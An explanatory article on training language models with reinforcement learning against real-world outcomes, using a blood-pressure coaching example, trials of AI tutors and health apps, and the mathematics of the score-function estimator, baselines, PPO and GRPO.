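# Training AI models on real-world outcomes: reinforcement learning, non-differentiable objectives and delayed effects

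## What it means to train a model on a real-world outcome

In reinforcement learning, an AI model produces an output, a person or a program scores it, and a training algorithm changes the model so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Researchers developed the method for tasks that involve many decisions in a row, and its best-known successes came in games, where the rules determine the score. Since the late 2010s, developers have also used it on language models, the systems behind chatbots. The score for a language model's text usually comes from someone's opinion of it or from a program that checks it. Training on a real-world outcome means basing the score on what happens after a person acts on the text. An AI tutor's explanation might be scored by the student's exam result, and a piece of health advice by the patient's health at their next clinic visit.

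For example, a language model might coach people with high blood pressure by sending them short messages. One user sits at a desk all day and has meant to exercise for years. A vague message on Sunday evening has no effect, but one that suggests a ten-minute walk after lunch on Monday leads her to put the walk in her calendar, which helps her follow through. Within a few weeks she is walking regularly, and a year later she still is and her blood pressure is under control. This is a causal chain, a series of events in which each helps cause the next. The events in the middle (the plan, the first walks and the habit) are its mediators. The developer wants the user's blood pressure under control, but can change only the model that writes the messages at the start of the chain.

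### Learning by imitation

A language model is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes in the text so far and gives a probability to every possible next token, usually a word or part of a word. Training it requires a loss, a number that is large when the model does badly. For text, the usual loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that came next. Suppose an expert coach wrote "take a ten-minute walk", and the model, given everything up to "ten-minute", gives "walk" a probability of 0.20. The loss is −ln 0.20, or about 1.61. At a probability of 0.25, it would be about 1.39.

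The derivative of the loss with respect to a parameter is the rate at which the loss changes as that parameter increases. The full list of derivatives, one per parameter, is the gradient, and a training step is

θ ← θ − α ∇L(θ)

where θ stands for the parameters, L for the loss, ∇L for its gradient and α for a small step size. A parameter whose increase would raise the loss goes down a little, and one whose increase would lower the loss goes up. After the step "walk" is slightly more probable in that position. Software can compute the gradient because every operation between the parameters and the loss is a known formula, so the chain rule of calculus carries the derivative back from one operation to the one before it. Engineers call this backpropagation.

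Developers first run this procedure on very large amounts of ordinary text, and then often on a smaller set of good examples, a step called supervised fine-tuning. In *Fine-tuning Large Language Models in Behavioral Psychology for Scalable Physical Activity Coaching* (2025), Mantena, Johnson and colleagues fine-tuned an existing language model to act as a coach, using 3,268 motivational messages and background reading on exercise and heart health. Twenty-five coaches and health psychologists had written the messages for people at different stages of readiness to exercise. When asked for a message to someone still thinking about exercise, the original model advised scheduling some into the daily routine, while the fine-tuned model proposed ten-minute daily walks, starting on Monday. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), the status quo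 is to treat coaching as instruction following, where developers collect data about the user, feed it to the model and have the model write personalised advice.

When a model is fine-tuned on an expert's messages, the loss measures how closely the model's words match the expert's. It would be the same whether the expert's message had led a thousand people to start walking or none. In *Mathematical methods of reinforcement learning*, Belomestny, Gasnikov and colleagues (2026) draw a similar contrast between fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce prepared answers, and reinforcement learning, which provides feedback on how useful the model's own answer was.

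### Learning from a score

In reinforcement learning, the model is called a policy. It assigns a probability to each possible output, or action, in a given situation. The reward is the number that scores an output, or a sequence of actions, during training. *An Invitation to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaeger and Geiger, 2023) presents the reward as a generalisation of the loss. The reward need not have a derivative, and training doesn't require knowing the correct action or the reward's formula, only the reward's value for the outputs that the model tries.

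For the coach, a round of training begins with a situation, such as the user's history and her latest reply. The policy draws one or more messages, usually several, at random according to its probabilities, and each receives a reward. In *Reinforcement Learning*, a chapter of his online book on training language models, Lambert describes the update as the product of two factors. The first is the direction to move the parameters to make a message more likely, and the second is a number for how good that message was. If the message about Monday's lunch scores +1 and "try to stay active" scores −1, the update makes the lunch message more probable and the vague one less so. Over many rounds, this raises the expected reward, which is the average reward over the messages the policy would draw.

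*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), an early application of reinforcement learning to text, treated each next word as an action and gave a single reward at the end of the sequence. The reward can be any score the developer chooses.

Training on a real-world outcome doesn't require anyone to write the ideal message, and the model may find one that no expert would have thought of. But a reward gives the model much less information than an expert's example does. The example supplies the right answer at every word, whereas the reward is one number for the whole message and carries no information about messages the model didn't try. If the model never produces a useful message, it has no success to learn from.

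### Why the outcome has no usable derivative

Three separate obstacles prevent developers from treating the user's blood pressure a year from now as a loss and computing its gradient like any other. People tend to use the word "non-differentiable" for all three.

One obstacle to differentiating the outcome is that words are discrete, with no intermediate steps between "walk" and "swim". A tiny change in the parameters either leaves the sampled message unchanged or replaces it with a different one, even if the formula that scores the message is smooth. *Learning Through Exploration*, a set of course notes, contrasts this with classification, where the loss uses the model's full list of probabilities and a known label. Classification requires no random sampling, so the loss can be differentiated directly. An AI coach that sends one message learns only how that message did.

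The score may also jump rather than change gradually. Suppose the reward is 1 when the user's systolic pressure, the higher figure in a reading, is under 130, and 0 otherwise. A fall from 150 to 140 then gets no reward. Software tests work the same way, so a program that fails because of one wrong character scores no better than an empty file. Jaeger and Geiger point out that such a step function has a derivative almost everywhere, but they count it as non-differentiable because that derivative is zero, which gives the algorithm no direction or distance.

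When a score jumps, developers often train on a smooth substitute instead, and sometimes the substitute is good enough. Jaeger and Geiger trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes. With the usual smooth loss, it classified 95.1% of validation pictures correctly. When they treated accuracy as a reward and trained the network to predict it, it classified 95.4% correctly. A score that jumps therefore does not by itself justify reinforcement learning. However, the smooth loss there required a correct label for every picture, and no one has such a label for what to tell a desk worker on a Sunday evening.

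The remaining obstacle is that the process that produces the score may be unknown. Wolfe, in *Basics of Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, observes that backpropagating through a human rating would require differentiating the human who gave it. The same problem arises with a market's response to an advertisement or an artery's response to a year of walking. It can also arise when no people are involved. Jaeger and Geiger give the example of a computer program's running time, which anyone can measure but which depends on the physical properties of the hardware.

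The blood-pressure coach faces all three obstacles, and each needs a different remedy. Scoring the coach on the pressure reading itself, instead of pass or fail, removes the jump in the score. Training a reward model, a second network that predicts the ratings people would give, replaces an unknown process with a known one but introduces the predictor's mistakes. With either remedy, the model's output still consists of discrete words.

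### Output quality, reward, outcome and utility

Output quality is how good a message is in itself, as judged by a competent person who knows the user's situation. The reward is whatever number the training algorithm receives. The outcome is what happens in the world after the user reads the message, and utility is how good that outcome is for her, whether or not anyone measures it. People call all four "performance", but any two of them can diverge.

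A model's responses can improve without earning more reward. Suppose an AI coach starts asking about knee pain before it proposes a walk. A physiotherapist would call that an improvement, but a program that awards a point for naming a day and a duration would give the question zero, and training would then remove the question.

*Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) describes using reinforcement learning to raise a translation system's BLEU score, which measures the overlap between a machine translation and a human one. The training raised the score of a combination of eight models by 0.81 points, but human judges comparing translations hardly noticed a difference. The paper gives several possible explanations, including a small sample of 500 examples, a gain too slight for judges to detect, and a mismatch between BLEU and the quality people perceive, but the result does not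 show which is correct.

In a health app, a model's reward can easily rise without the outcome improving. *Impact of Push Notifications on Physical Activity and Sodium Intake* (Golbus, Dorsch and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in which a program decided at random, four times a day, whether to send people with high blood pressure a notification about activity, one about diet, or nothing. The data cover 287 people and 187,517 such decisions. A diet notification nearly doubled the chance that the person used the app within the hour. The researchers acknowledge that they did not plan this analysis in advance, but the effect was large and precisely estimated. Diet notifications did not increase the number of lower-salt food choices that people recorded over the next day, and activity notifications did not increase steps in the following hour. An algorithm rewarded for app use would still have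 learned to send more diet notifications.

A language-model coach produced a similar split. *Bloom* (Jörke, Chung and colleagues, 2025) gave 54 people an exercise app for four weeks, with or without a chatbot coach. People with the chatbot spent more than five times as long in the app. Both groups became more active, and the chatbot group showed no clear advantage in activity, though the study was too small to rule one out. People with the chatbot also reported enjoying exercise more and being kinder to themselves when they missed a goal, which a step counter cannot measure. The chatbot may have increased utility without increasing activity, the outcome most people would have chosen to measure.

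The outcome can also improve when utility does not. The desk worker might lower her blood pressure by walking every day for a year, but keep walking on a worsening knee because the messages make her feel guilty whenever she rests.

### Where on the chain the reward comes from

Rewards differ mainly in how far along the causal chain someone takes the measurement. For the health coach the options look like this:

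| Source of the reward | In the coaching example | Wait for a score | What stays unobserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| A rater's preference | Someone compares two draft messages | Minutes | Whether any user would act on them |
| An automatic check | A program looks for a day and a duration | Under a second | Whether the advice suits this user |
| User behaviour | A phone counts the next day's steps | A day or more | Whether the habit lasts and improves health |
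| A late outcome | A blood-pressure reading after a year | A year | What the improvement cost the user |

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that raters' preferences became the standard reward for chatbots because good behaviour in an assistant is hard to write down as a formula. Developers collect comparisons, train a reward model on them and use its predictions as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning from human feedback. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that a rater can often tell which of two answers is more helpful without being able to write the ideal one. It also notes that an objective learned from a finite set of comparisons is a proxy, with gaps wherever comparisons are missing.

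Mantena and colleagues used preferences to evaluate their coach, not to train it. Of 632 people, 68% preferred the model's messages to the experts' when both matched their readiness to exercise. Two behavioural scientists, who did not know which messages came from the model, rated its messages at 4.4 out of 5 for perceived effectiveness and the experts' at 2.8. Neither result shows whether the messages led people to walk, which the researchers did not measure.

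Automatic checks work best in mathematics and programming, where a program can verify an answer or run the code. Lambert notes in *Lecture 3* that the same policy-gradient methods (which include the update described above) work for both kinds of reward. The check's position relative to the goal does change. In an arithmetic exercise the correct answer is the goal, so the check comes at the end of the chain, whereas any check on a coach's text comes at the very beginning.

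Clinical trials have already tested algorithms that learn from rewards based on user behaviour, although these algorithms chose messages or their components rather than composing text freely. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) describes a trial in people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. Each morning, an algorithm chose the type and timing of one group's texts to increase that day's step count. Over 24 weeks, this group's daily steps rose by an estimated 19%, against 1.6% among people who received randomly chosen texts and 3.9% among people who received only a weekly question about their mood. These percentages somewhat overstate the algorithm's advantage, because its group started from a lower estimated level (3,197 steps a day, against 3,698 and 3,480), and by the end the three groups'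 estimates were within 200 steps of one another.

In *The impact of using reinforcement learning to personalize communication on medication adherence*, Lauffenburger, Yom-Tov and colleagues (2024) trained their algorithm on data from electronic pill bottles that record each opening. Among 60 people with diabetes, adherence after adjustment was 13.6 percentage points higher with the algorithm's texts than without them (confidence interval 1.7 to 27.1). The comparison group received no texts, so the trial cannot show how much of the difference came from the algorithm's choice of messages rather than from receiving messages at all.

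Steps and pill bottles are still mediators, and improving a mediator may not improve the final outcome. The notifications that Golbus and colleagues studied were part of a larger six-month programme that included goal setting and feedback in an app. The programme as a whole increased activity and reduced salt intake, but it did not lower systolic pressure any more than home monitoring alone. *Artificial intelligence applications in exercise and physical activity for public health*, a review, describes another six-month trial, by Persell and colleagues, in which a conversational coaching app made people more confident about controlling their blood pressure. Their systolic pressure ended 2.0 points lower than the comparison group's, a difference that chance could explain. Rewarding that coach for users' confidence would have counted it as a success, while rewarding it for lower blood pressure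 would have given it little or no credit and made the developers wait six months for the score.

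## Why good outputs often fail to produce real benefit

Training changes what a model writes, but better text may not help if the benefit is lost after the user receives it. A developer should therefore find out where the benefit is being lost before choosing a reward.

A good output can fail to produce a benefit in four ways. First, the user may never use it. The desk worker with high blood pressure, for instance, might leave the coach's message unread. Second, the user may misunderstand the output, or the model may misunderstand the user. The desk worker might take "a ten-minute walk" to mean the stroll to the canteen that she already takes. Third, the user may use the output as intended and then get stuck at the next step. The desk worker might put a proper walk in her calendar and find that meetings fill every lunch hour. Fourth, the outcome may depend mostly on things the output doesn't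 affect. The desk worker might walk every day while her blood pressure stays high because she keeps forgetting her tablets.

Losses at successive steps compound. Suppose 20% of users read a message, half of those understand it, and half of those who understand it can act on it. Then 5% of users act. A rewrite that every reader understood would raise the figure to 10%. Getting everyone to read the original message would raise it to 25%, if the new readers behaved like the existing ones.

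### Outputs that nobody uses

Schools are a good place to study unused outputs, because they test students whether or not the students used the software. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) describes what education researchers call the five-percent problem, a rule of thumb that only about 5% of students use a learning program as its makers recommend. In three randomised trials of AI tutors reported in 2026, usage and results both varied widely.

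The trial with the most use took place in Sierra Leone. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 48 mathematics classrooms. Half of the classrooms, chosen at random, used the Gemini model's tutoring mode for eight weeks. In half of their lessons, teachers introduced the topic, had students work with Gemini in pairs, led a discussion and summed up. About 69% of students reached the 12 hours of use that the researchers had asked for. On a test that an outside company wrote and ran, the Gemini classrooms gained 0.26 standard deviations more than the others (confidence interval 0.03 to 0.49), enough to move a student from the middle of the group to about the 60th percentile. Students who started out stronger gained more.

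*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial in 18 Tennessee middle schools, where randomly chosen grades spent their remedial mathematics sessions on Khan Academy, a website of lessons and exercises. Its AI tutor, Khanmigo, was one click away and coached students instead of giving them answers. Students had to attend the sessions but could ignore the tutor. Scores rose by 0.06 to 0.08 standard deviations a year relative to the other grades. According to message records from the second year, 96% of students tried the tutor, but the median student wrote to it in only 17% of the exercise sessions in which they made a mistake. Only about one message in seven contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning.

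The third trial gave university students an assistant and let them decide whether to use it. Liu, Sweet and colleagues (2026), in *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, studied 2,379 students taught by 30 instructors at the University of Maryland. Half of the instructors added the assistant to their courses. In comparisons between sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in sections with the assistant. Across all courses they were 0.29 lower, but this result is less certain. Bartanen (2026), in *AI tutoring lowers student performance and engagement. Or does it?*, points out that only about 15% of the students with access ever used the assistant, which the study's abstract doesn't mention.

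| Trial | Who started the use | Amount of use | Compared with | Effect, in standard deviations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google, Sierra Leone | Teachers, during lessons | 69% of students reached 12 hours | Ordinary lessons | +0.26 on a mathematics test |
| Oreopoulos and Low, Tennessee | Mostly students, during required practice | Median student wrote in 17% of sessions with a mistake | Usual remedial lessons, often with other software | +0.06 to +0.08 a year on a mathematics test |
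| Liu and colleagues, Maryland | Students, whenever they chose | About 15% ever used it | Same or similar courses without it | −0.37 in final grades, same-course sections |

Trials with more use had better results, but they differed in too many other ways to prove that use was the reason. The students ranged from 12-year-olds to undergraduates, and the Sierra Leone trial tested Gemini together with pair work and a lesson plan. Putting a tutor in front of students also doesn't guarantee that they will talk to it. In January 2026 Khan Academy made Khanmigo open automatically shortly after the page loaded, and Oreopoulos and Low found no detectable change in how often students wrote to it.

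Poor tutoring seems a less likely explanation. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found that the two kinds of tutoring produced equivalent gains. Those students were in a tutoring session, whereas the typical Tennessee student tried the tutor but didn't write to it after most mistakes.

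How teachers use a tool may matter more. In *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026), instructors designed AI tools for their own classes with technical help from the researchers. The tools included practice tutors, coaches that answer with questions, and simulated business clients. Across 7,200 students, scores on exams taken without AI rose by 0.26 standard deviations at the class level (confidence interval 0.02 to 0.51). By contrast, Bartanen notes that only two instructors at Maryland ended the term with the assistant set to guide students instead of answering directly. Li and colleagues could not tell which designs worked best. They also found no detectable change in students' engagement or satisfaction, so a developer who had used either as the reward would have seen no sign that the tools worked.

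### Outputs that people misunderstand

A person can also read a model's answer and come away with the wrong idea. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) measured how often this happens with medical advice. The researchers gave 1,298 people in Britain written scenarios, such as a student who develops a sudden, severe headache at the cinema. Each participant had to name the conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge.

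When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and the comparison group had 1.76 times their odds of naming one. The models alone chose the right course of action in 56.3% of cases, while people using them did so in fewer than 44.2%, no better than the comparison group.

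In the transcripts, a relevant condition came up in about 69% of conversations, averaged over the three models. So about 26 percentage points' worth of correct answers were lost before the model named the condition, and at least 34 more were lost between the conversation and the participant's answer. Better medical knowledge would have recovered very little of this. If the later losses had stayed in proportion, a model that was right about every written scenario would have raised the participants' figure from 34.5% to about 36%.

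The first loss came partly from users leaving out information. In 16 of 30 transcripts that the researchers read closely, the user's first message contained only part of the necessary information, and users added more symptoms later in only seven of those 16. The models also made mistakes. Two users described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words, but one received advice to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

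The second loss occurred because the models suggested both right and wrong conditions, and participants couldn't reliably tell them apart. The models mentioned 2.21 conditions per conversation on average, of which 34% were correct. Of the conditions participants then listed, 38.7% were correct, only slightly better than if they had picked from the models' suggestions at random.

The participants were acting out scenarios, and people with real symptoms may describe them differently. Newer models have overtaken the three in the study, so its percentages are not estimates for current models. These limitations weaken the study's warning about testing less, because scores on medical exam questions were largely unrelated to how well people did with the same model on the same topic.

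*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls the distance between a patient's first words and a complete written case the preformulation gap. Doctors close it by asking questions. The paper cites an older study of 80 new outpatients, in which doctors' diagnoses based on the referral letter and the patient's history matched the final diagnosis in 66 cases. Exam questions supply the complete case, so a model gets no credit for asking about a symptom the patient hasn't mentioned, such as a stiff neck. Training could help models close the gap, but only if the reward depends on the whole conversation and on what the patient understands at the end of it.

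### When the next step is the bottleneck

Sometimes people understand and use a good output but don't get the benefit it was meant to produce. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning* (2026) reports an experiment in which 75 of 153 students learning to write mathematical proofs got AI help earlier than the rest. Most of them used it, and their homework scores rose by 2.56 points. On the next midterm, which they took without AI, they did no better than the others (an estimated 2.47 points lower, with a confidence interval from 5.60 lower to 0.66 higher). The homework was supposed to make students practise reasoning, but students can complete it with a good proof from a model without doing that practice.

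The same thing can happen when the user is an intermediary. FutureEd's *From the Field* describes a trial that gave teachers an AI assistant for tasks such as planning lessons. Their students felt less motivated to learn, and students of teachers who were weaker before the trial scored lower on final exams. Alp Sungu, who led the study, suggested that teachers might be using AI as a crutch. A class may benefit less from a well-written lesson plan than from the thinking a teacher does while writing one.

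After a model writes code, a developer often has to check it. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. In the trial, 16 experienced developers completed 246 real tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when the developers could use AI. They spent less time writing code and searching for information, but more time writing prompts, waiting and reviewing the model's output. They had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards still believed it had saved them 20%.

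That slowdown was measured with early-2025 tools. METR's follow-up, *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026), estimated that developers from the first trial now finished tasks in 18% less time with AI, though the confidence interval ran from 38% less to 9% more. For newly recruited developers the estimate was 4% less. METR considers these figures unreliable because some developers declined to take part rather than work without AI, and others held back the tasks for which they most wanted it. This probably made the measured benefit too small. METR concluded that AI was likely speeding developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that the data were weak evidence of how much more. Developers in the first trial misjudged how AI affected their speed, which is still a good reason to time people's work as well as asking them about it.

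When AI speeds up one step, work can pile up at the next. Codreanu and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Science*, surveyed 637 British and American scientists, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, and about 25% said it had shrunk. They conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking. These figures are the scientists' own estimates, and a longer list of ideas may be a good sign. But a laboratory that can run only four experiments a month will run four whether a model proposes five hypotheses or fifty. The extra proposals help only if the best four of fifty are better than the best four of five, and someone can identify them. A developer building a model for that laboratory would do better to reward it for picking hypotheses that survive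 testing than for producing plausible ones.

### When other things decide the outcome

The drop of 0.29 standard deviations in the Maryland trial is hard to explain by what the assistant wrote. If the whole drop came from the 15% of students who used it, they would have lost nearly two standard deviations on average, enough to take a middling student to around the third percentile. And according to the University of Maryland's *Fall 2025 AI Research Study*, the findings held even for students who had access and didn't use it. Bartanen argues that such a large effect from so little use isn't credible. Having the assistant in a course may have changed how instructors taught or how students behaved. Participation in online course activities such as quizzes and discussions did fall, by 0.90 standard deviations. With only 30 instructors, chance differences between the two groups could also have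 contributed. On any of these explanations, an assistant trained on final grades would have received low scores for reasons that had little to do with its answers.

A model can receive undeserved credit in the same way. Oreopoulos and Low estimate that students in their trial gained 0.0072 standard deviations per hour of practice. Earlier research on Khan Academy without Khanmigo had put the gain at 0.0047 per hour on average, and at 0.0086 in classrooms that used their practice time most efficiently. The exercises alone could therefore account for the improvement. Khanmigo may still have helped the students who did talk to it, but a developer who rewarded the tutor for every rise in test scores would mostly have been rewarding it for the effect of the exercises.

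Comparing users with non-users doesn't solve this problem, because the two groups usually differ already. Barshay describes a mathematics tutor called Goblins that an Arizona school district gave to 6,000 students. Those who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher at the end of the year than similar students who used it less or not at all, but they may have been keener on mathematics. Advertisers face the same difficulty with customers who would have bought the product anyway, so Facebook's advertising experiments withheld advertisements from a random group. The less the output contributes to the outcome, the more people such an experiment needs.

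### Yao's utility problem

In his April 2025 essay *The Second Half*, Shunyu Yao, then a researcher at OpenAI, observed that AI had beaten world champions at chess and Go and outscored most people on university and bar exams, yet the world had not changed much, at least by economic measures. He named this the utility problem and called it "the most important problem for AI". He blamed the way researchers test models. Typical benchmarks leave out the person a real assistant has to deal with throughout a task. They also treat each task as separate, although an employee who fixes one fault in a company's code is better prepared for the next. Yao wanted researchers to design tests that resemble real use and then improve models against them.

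The medical study directly supports the first half of his diagnosis. The same models' accuracy fell from 94.9% to under 34.5% when a person had to describe the problem and interpret the answer, and exam-style benchmarks did not predict this drop. METR's first trial is consistent with the second half. Its developers had worked on their projects for years, and the models started each task without that experience, although the trial did not isolate this as the cause of the slowdown.

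Yao's explanation fits the tutors less well. A more realistic test would have shown that Tennessee students rarely wrote to Khanmigo, but not how to make a 12-year-old ask for help. In Sierra Leone, teachers and a timetable solved that problem with a general-purpose product. The explanation fits the scientists' backlog even less. A test that measured the hours a real scientist saved would have shown a success while her untested hypotheses accumulated. Realistic tests can find the loss in all of these cases, but whether training a better model is the remedy depends on where the loss occurs.

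### Finding the largest loss

A developer can look for the loss with a fairly small study before any training starts.

1. Name the decision or action that the output is supposed to change, and whose it is. "Improve heart health" is too vague to observe, whereas "the user takes a walk on Monday that she wouldn't otherwise have taken" is something a phone can record.
2. Give the model to a random group of users and withhold it from another, then measure that action in both. Count everyone who was offered the model, including those who ignored it, because leaving them out would hide the most common loss.
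3. Count how many people reach each step between the output and the action, and find out why the others stopped. Test the model alone on the same cases too, so that its own mistakes don't get mixed up with what happens afterwards.

Suppose 1,000 users receive the coach's message about a Monday walk. Of these, 700 read it, 650 can say correctly what it proposed, 200 make a plan and 150 take a walk that day. In a comparison group of the same size, 120 walk, so the message added about 30 walks. The largest drop by far is between understanding the proposal and planning to follow it. Some of the 450 who understood but made no plan already walk on Mondays and don't need one. If interviews showed that most of the others had a meeting at lunchtime, training might help, because the coach could learn to ask about their schedules. If they were free at lunchtime but had nowhere safe to walk, a better-written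 message would do little.

The developer can check this cheaply by having a human coach who knows each user's schedule write the messages for another random group. If that group takes many more walks, the messages are worth improving. If it doesn't, a better model probably won't make much difference, although training may occasionally find a message that no coach would have tried.

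## Getting a gradient from an objective that cannot be differentiated

Suppose the human coach's messages do get many more people walking, so the developer decides the model is worth training. The reward is 1 if the user, a desk worker, takes a walk on Monday and 0 if she doesn't. Her behavior can't be differentiated, but training doesn't require that, because the model's parameters affect the reward only by changing the probability of each message, and software can differentiate those probabilities.

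### The score-function estimator

The policy gives a message y with probability p(y), and R(y) is the reward for that message. The expected reward, E[R(y)], is the sum of p(y)R(y) over every possible message. The developer wants the gradient of this sum with respect to the parameters θ.

1. Only p(y) depends on θ. Changing the parameters changes how often the model sends a message, not how the user reacts to it. So ∇E[R(y)] = Σ R(y) ∇p(y).
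2. There are far too many possible messages to add up. Sampling doesn't help yet either, because this sum is not an average over messages that the policy would draw. The rule for differentiating a logarithm solves the problem. Since ∇log p(y) = ∇p(y) / p(y), each ∇p(y) equals p(y) ∇log p(y).
3. Substituting this into the sum gives Σ p(y) R(y) ∇log p(y), which is an average over the policy's own messages:

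∇E[R(y)] = E[R(y) ∇log p(y)]

To estimate the gradient, the developer samples some messages, multiplies the reward R for each message by the gradient of that message's log-probability, and averages the results. This requires the value of R but not its derivative, so R can come from a step counter, a market or a person, and it can be partly random. If the same message gets one user to walk but not another, the estimate is still right on average, as long as the parameters affect the outcome only through the message.

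Statisticians call ∇log p(y) the score function and the whole method the score-function estimator. This "score" is unrelated to the score that a message earns. *Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca et al., 2019) reports that several groups derived the method in the 1960s, one of them to design stable nuclear reactors. Reinforcement learning researchers know it as REINFORCE, the name of Ronald Williams's 1992 algorithm.

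The log-probability of a text message is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, which is the quantity that supervised fine-tuning raises. When a message earns a reward of 1, the estimator therefore gives the same update that fine-tuning would make if an expert had written that message. A reward of 2 doubles the step, and a negative reward reverses it.

The derivation fails if changing θ changes which outputs are possible. Mohamed and colleagues give the example of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and θ, where the reward is the number itself. The expected reward is θ/2, so its slope is 1/2, but the estimator gives −1/2 because it does not account for the larger numbers that become possible when θ rises. A language model normally gives every token a nonzero probability, which avoids the problem unless the developer bars unlikely tokens during sampling.

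### A slope where the reward has none

Suppose a policy outputs a number x, drawn from a normal distribution with mean θ and variance 1. The reward is 1 if x is above 0, and 0 otherwise. The reward is flat on both sides of 0, so its derivative with respect to x is zero almost everywhere.

The expected reward is the probability that x is above 0. It rises smoothly with θ, from 50% at θ = 0 to 54% at θ = 0.1. The slope of the expected reward at θ = 0 is the height of the normal curve at its centre, 1/√(2π), or about 0.399.

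The estimator gives the same number. For a normal distribution with variance 1, the derivative of log p(x) with respect to θ is x − θ. So at θ = 0, a sample above 0 gives an estimate of x, and a sample below 0 gives an estimate of 0. The average over many samples is 0.399. Random sampling smooths out the jump, because a small increase in θ slightly raises the fraction of samples above 0.

### Baselines

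Suppose a policy chooses between reply A, which earns a reward of 1, and reply B, which earns 0. It has one parameter, θ, and picks A with probability 1/(1 + e^−θ), the sigmoid function. At θ = 0, this probability is 0.5 and the true slope of expected reward is 0.25. The derivative of the log-probability is 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. Multiplying it by the reward gives a one-draw estimate of 0.5 if the policy picks A and 0 if it picks B. These estimates average 0.25, but each one is off by 0.25.

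A baseline is a reference value that the developer subtracts from the reward. With a baseline of 0.5, A's reward is 0.5 above it and B's is 0.5 below, and both draws give a gradient estimate of exactly 0.25. The table also shows the effect of adding 10 to every reward.

| Rewards for A and B | Baseline | Estimate from A | Estimate from B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | None | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 |
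| 1 and 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | 0.5 | 5.25 | −4.75 | 0.25 |
| 11 and 10 | 10.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

Adding 10 to both rewards without changing the baseline puts both far above it, so the update raises the probability of whichever reply the policy drew, even if it was B. The estimates still average to the correct slope, but each one is off by 5. The developer would need to average 400 draws to bring the standard error down to 0.25, which is as large as the slope.

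Subtracting a baseline from the reward leaves the average gradient estimate unchanged because the average of ∇log p(y) is zero. That average equals the gradient of the sum of the probabilities, which is zero because the probabilities always add up to 1. The baseline can depend on the situation, but not on which message the policy drew.

A good baseline for the coach would depend on the user. Whatever the model writes, it gets a reward of 1 for someone who walks every day and 0 for someone with a broken ankle. If the developer subtracts a prediction of what each user would do anyway, most of this difference disappears. Mohamed and colleagues recommend always using at least a running average of past rewards as the baseline, although they note that this doesn't guarantee less noise.

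### PPO and GRPO

The advantage is the reward minus the baseline. Lambert explains that the policy-gradient algorithms used to train language models differ mainly in how they estimate advantages and how they keep an update from changing the model too much.

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) takes its baseline from a value function, a second large network that learns to predict the remaining reward from the text so far. PPO also lets the developer take more than one training step on the same batch of outputs. The score-function estimator assumes on-policy data, meaning outputs from the current version of the model, but the model changes after the first step. PPO corrects for this by multiplying each token's advantage by the token's new probability divided by its old one. On the first step this ratio is 1, so the gradient is the ordinary score-function estimate.

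PPO then removes the incentive to move the ratio outside a set range, often 0.8 to 1.2. Suppose "walk" had a probability of 0.20 when the coach wrote a successful message. Once its probability reaches 0.24, a ratio of 1.2, that message stops pushing it higher. PPO does this because the old outputs become a poorer guide as the model moves away from the version that wrote them.

Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, does without the value network. It draws several replies to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Ba, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning*, give the advantage of each reply as

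advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

and the algorithm applies this number to every token in the reply. If one of four messages earns 1 and the others 0, the successful message has an advantage of 1.73 and the others −0.58 each. GRPO uses the same kind of limit as PPO.

Dividing by the standard deviation gives rewards of 0.51, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.50 the same four advantages as rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. If the score is noisy, a chance difference within a group can therefore affect the update as much as a real one.

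GRPO also requires several replies to the same situation. A program can check eight solutions to one algebra problem, but the desk worker reads only one message on Sunday evening. A developer who trains on her behaviour can get the baseline from a value function or from similar users. The developer can instead score all eight messages with a reward model or a simulated user, but the substitute's errors then affect the scores.

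To preserve what the model could already do, developers often penalize it for moving away from a frozen copy of itself made before reinforcement learning. They measure the distance by KL divergence, which is larger when the two models assign very different probabilities to the same text.

### From text metrics to preferences and checks

Researchers first applied the estimator to text by training models on the metrics they already used for evaluation. In *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015), Ranzato and colleagues trained translation models on BLEU and summarization models on ROUGE, which both measure overlap with human text. They started with a model trained by imitation, because a random policy would almost never produce anything resembling a human sentence. They then trained on the reward for a gradually larger part of each sequence, starting with the last words.

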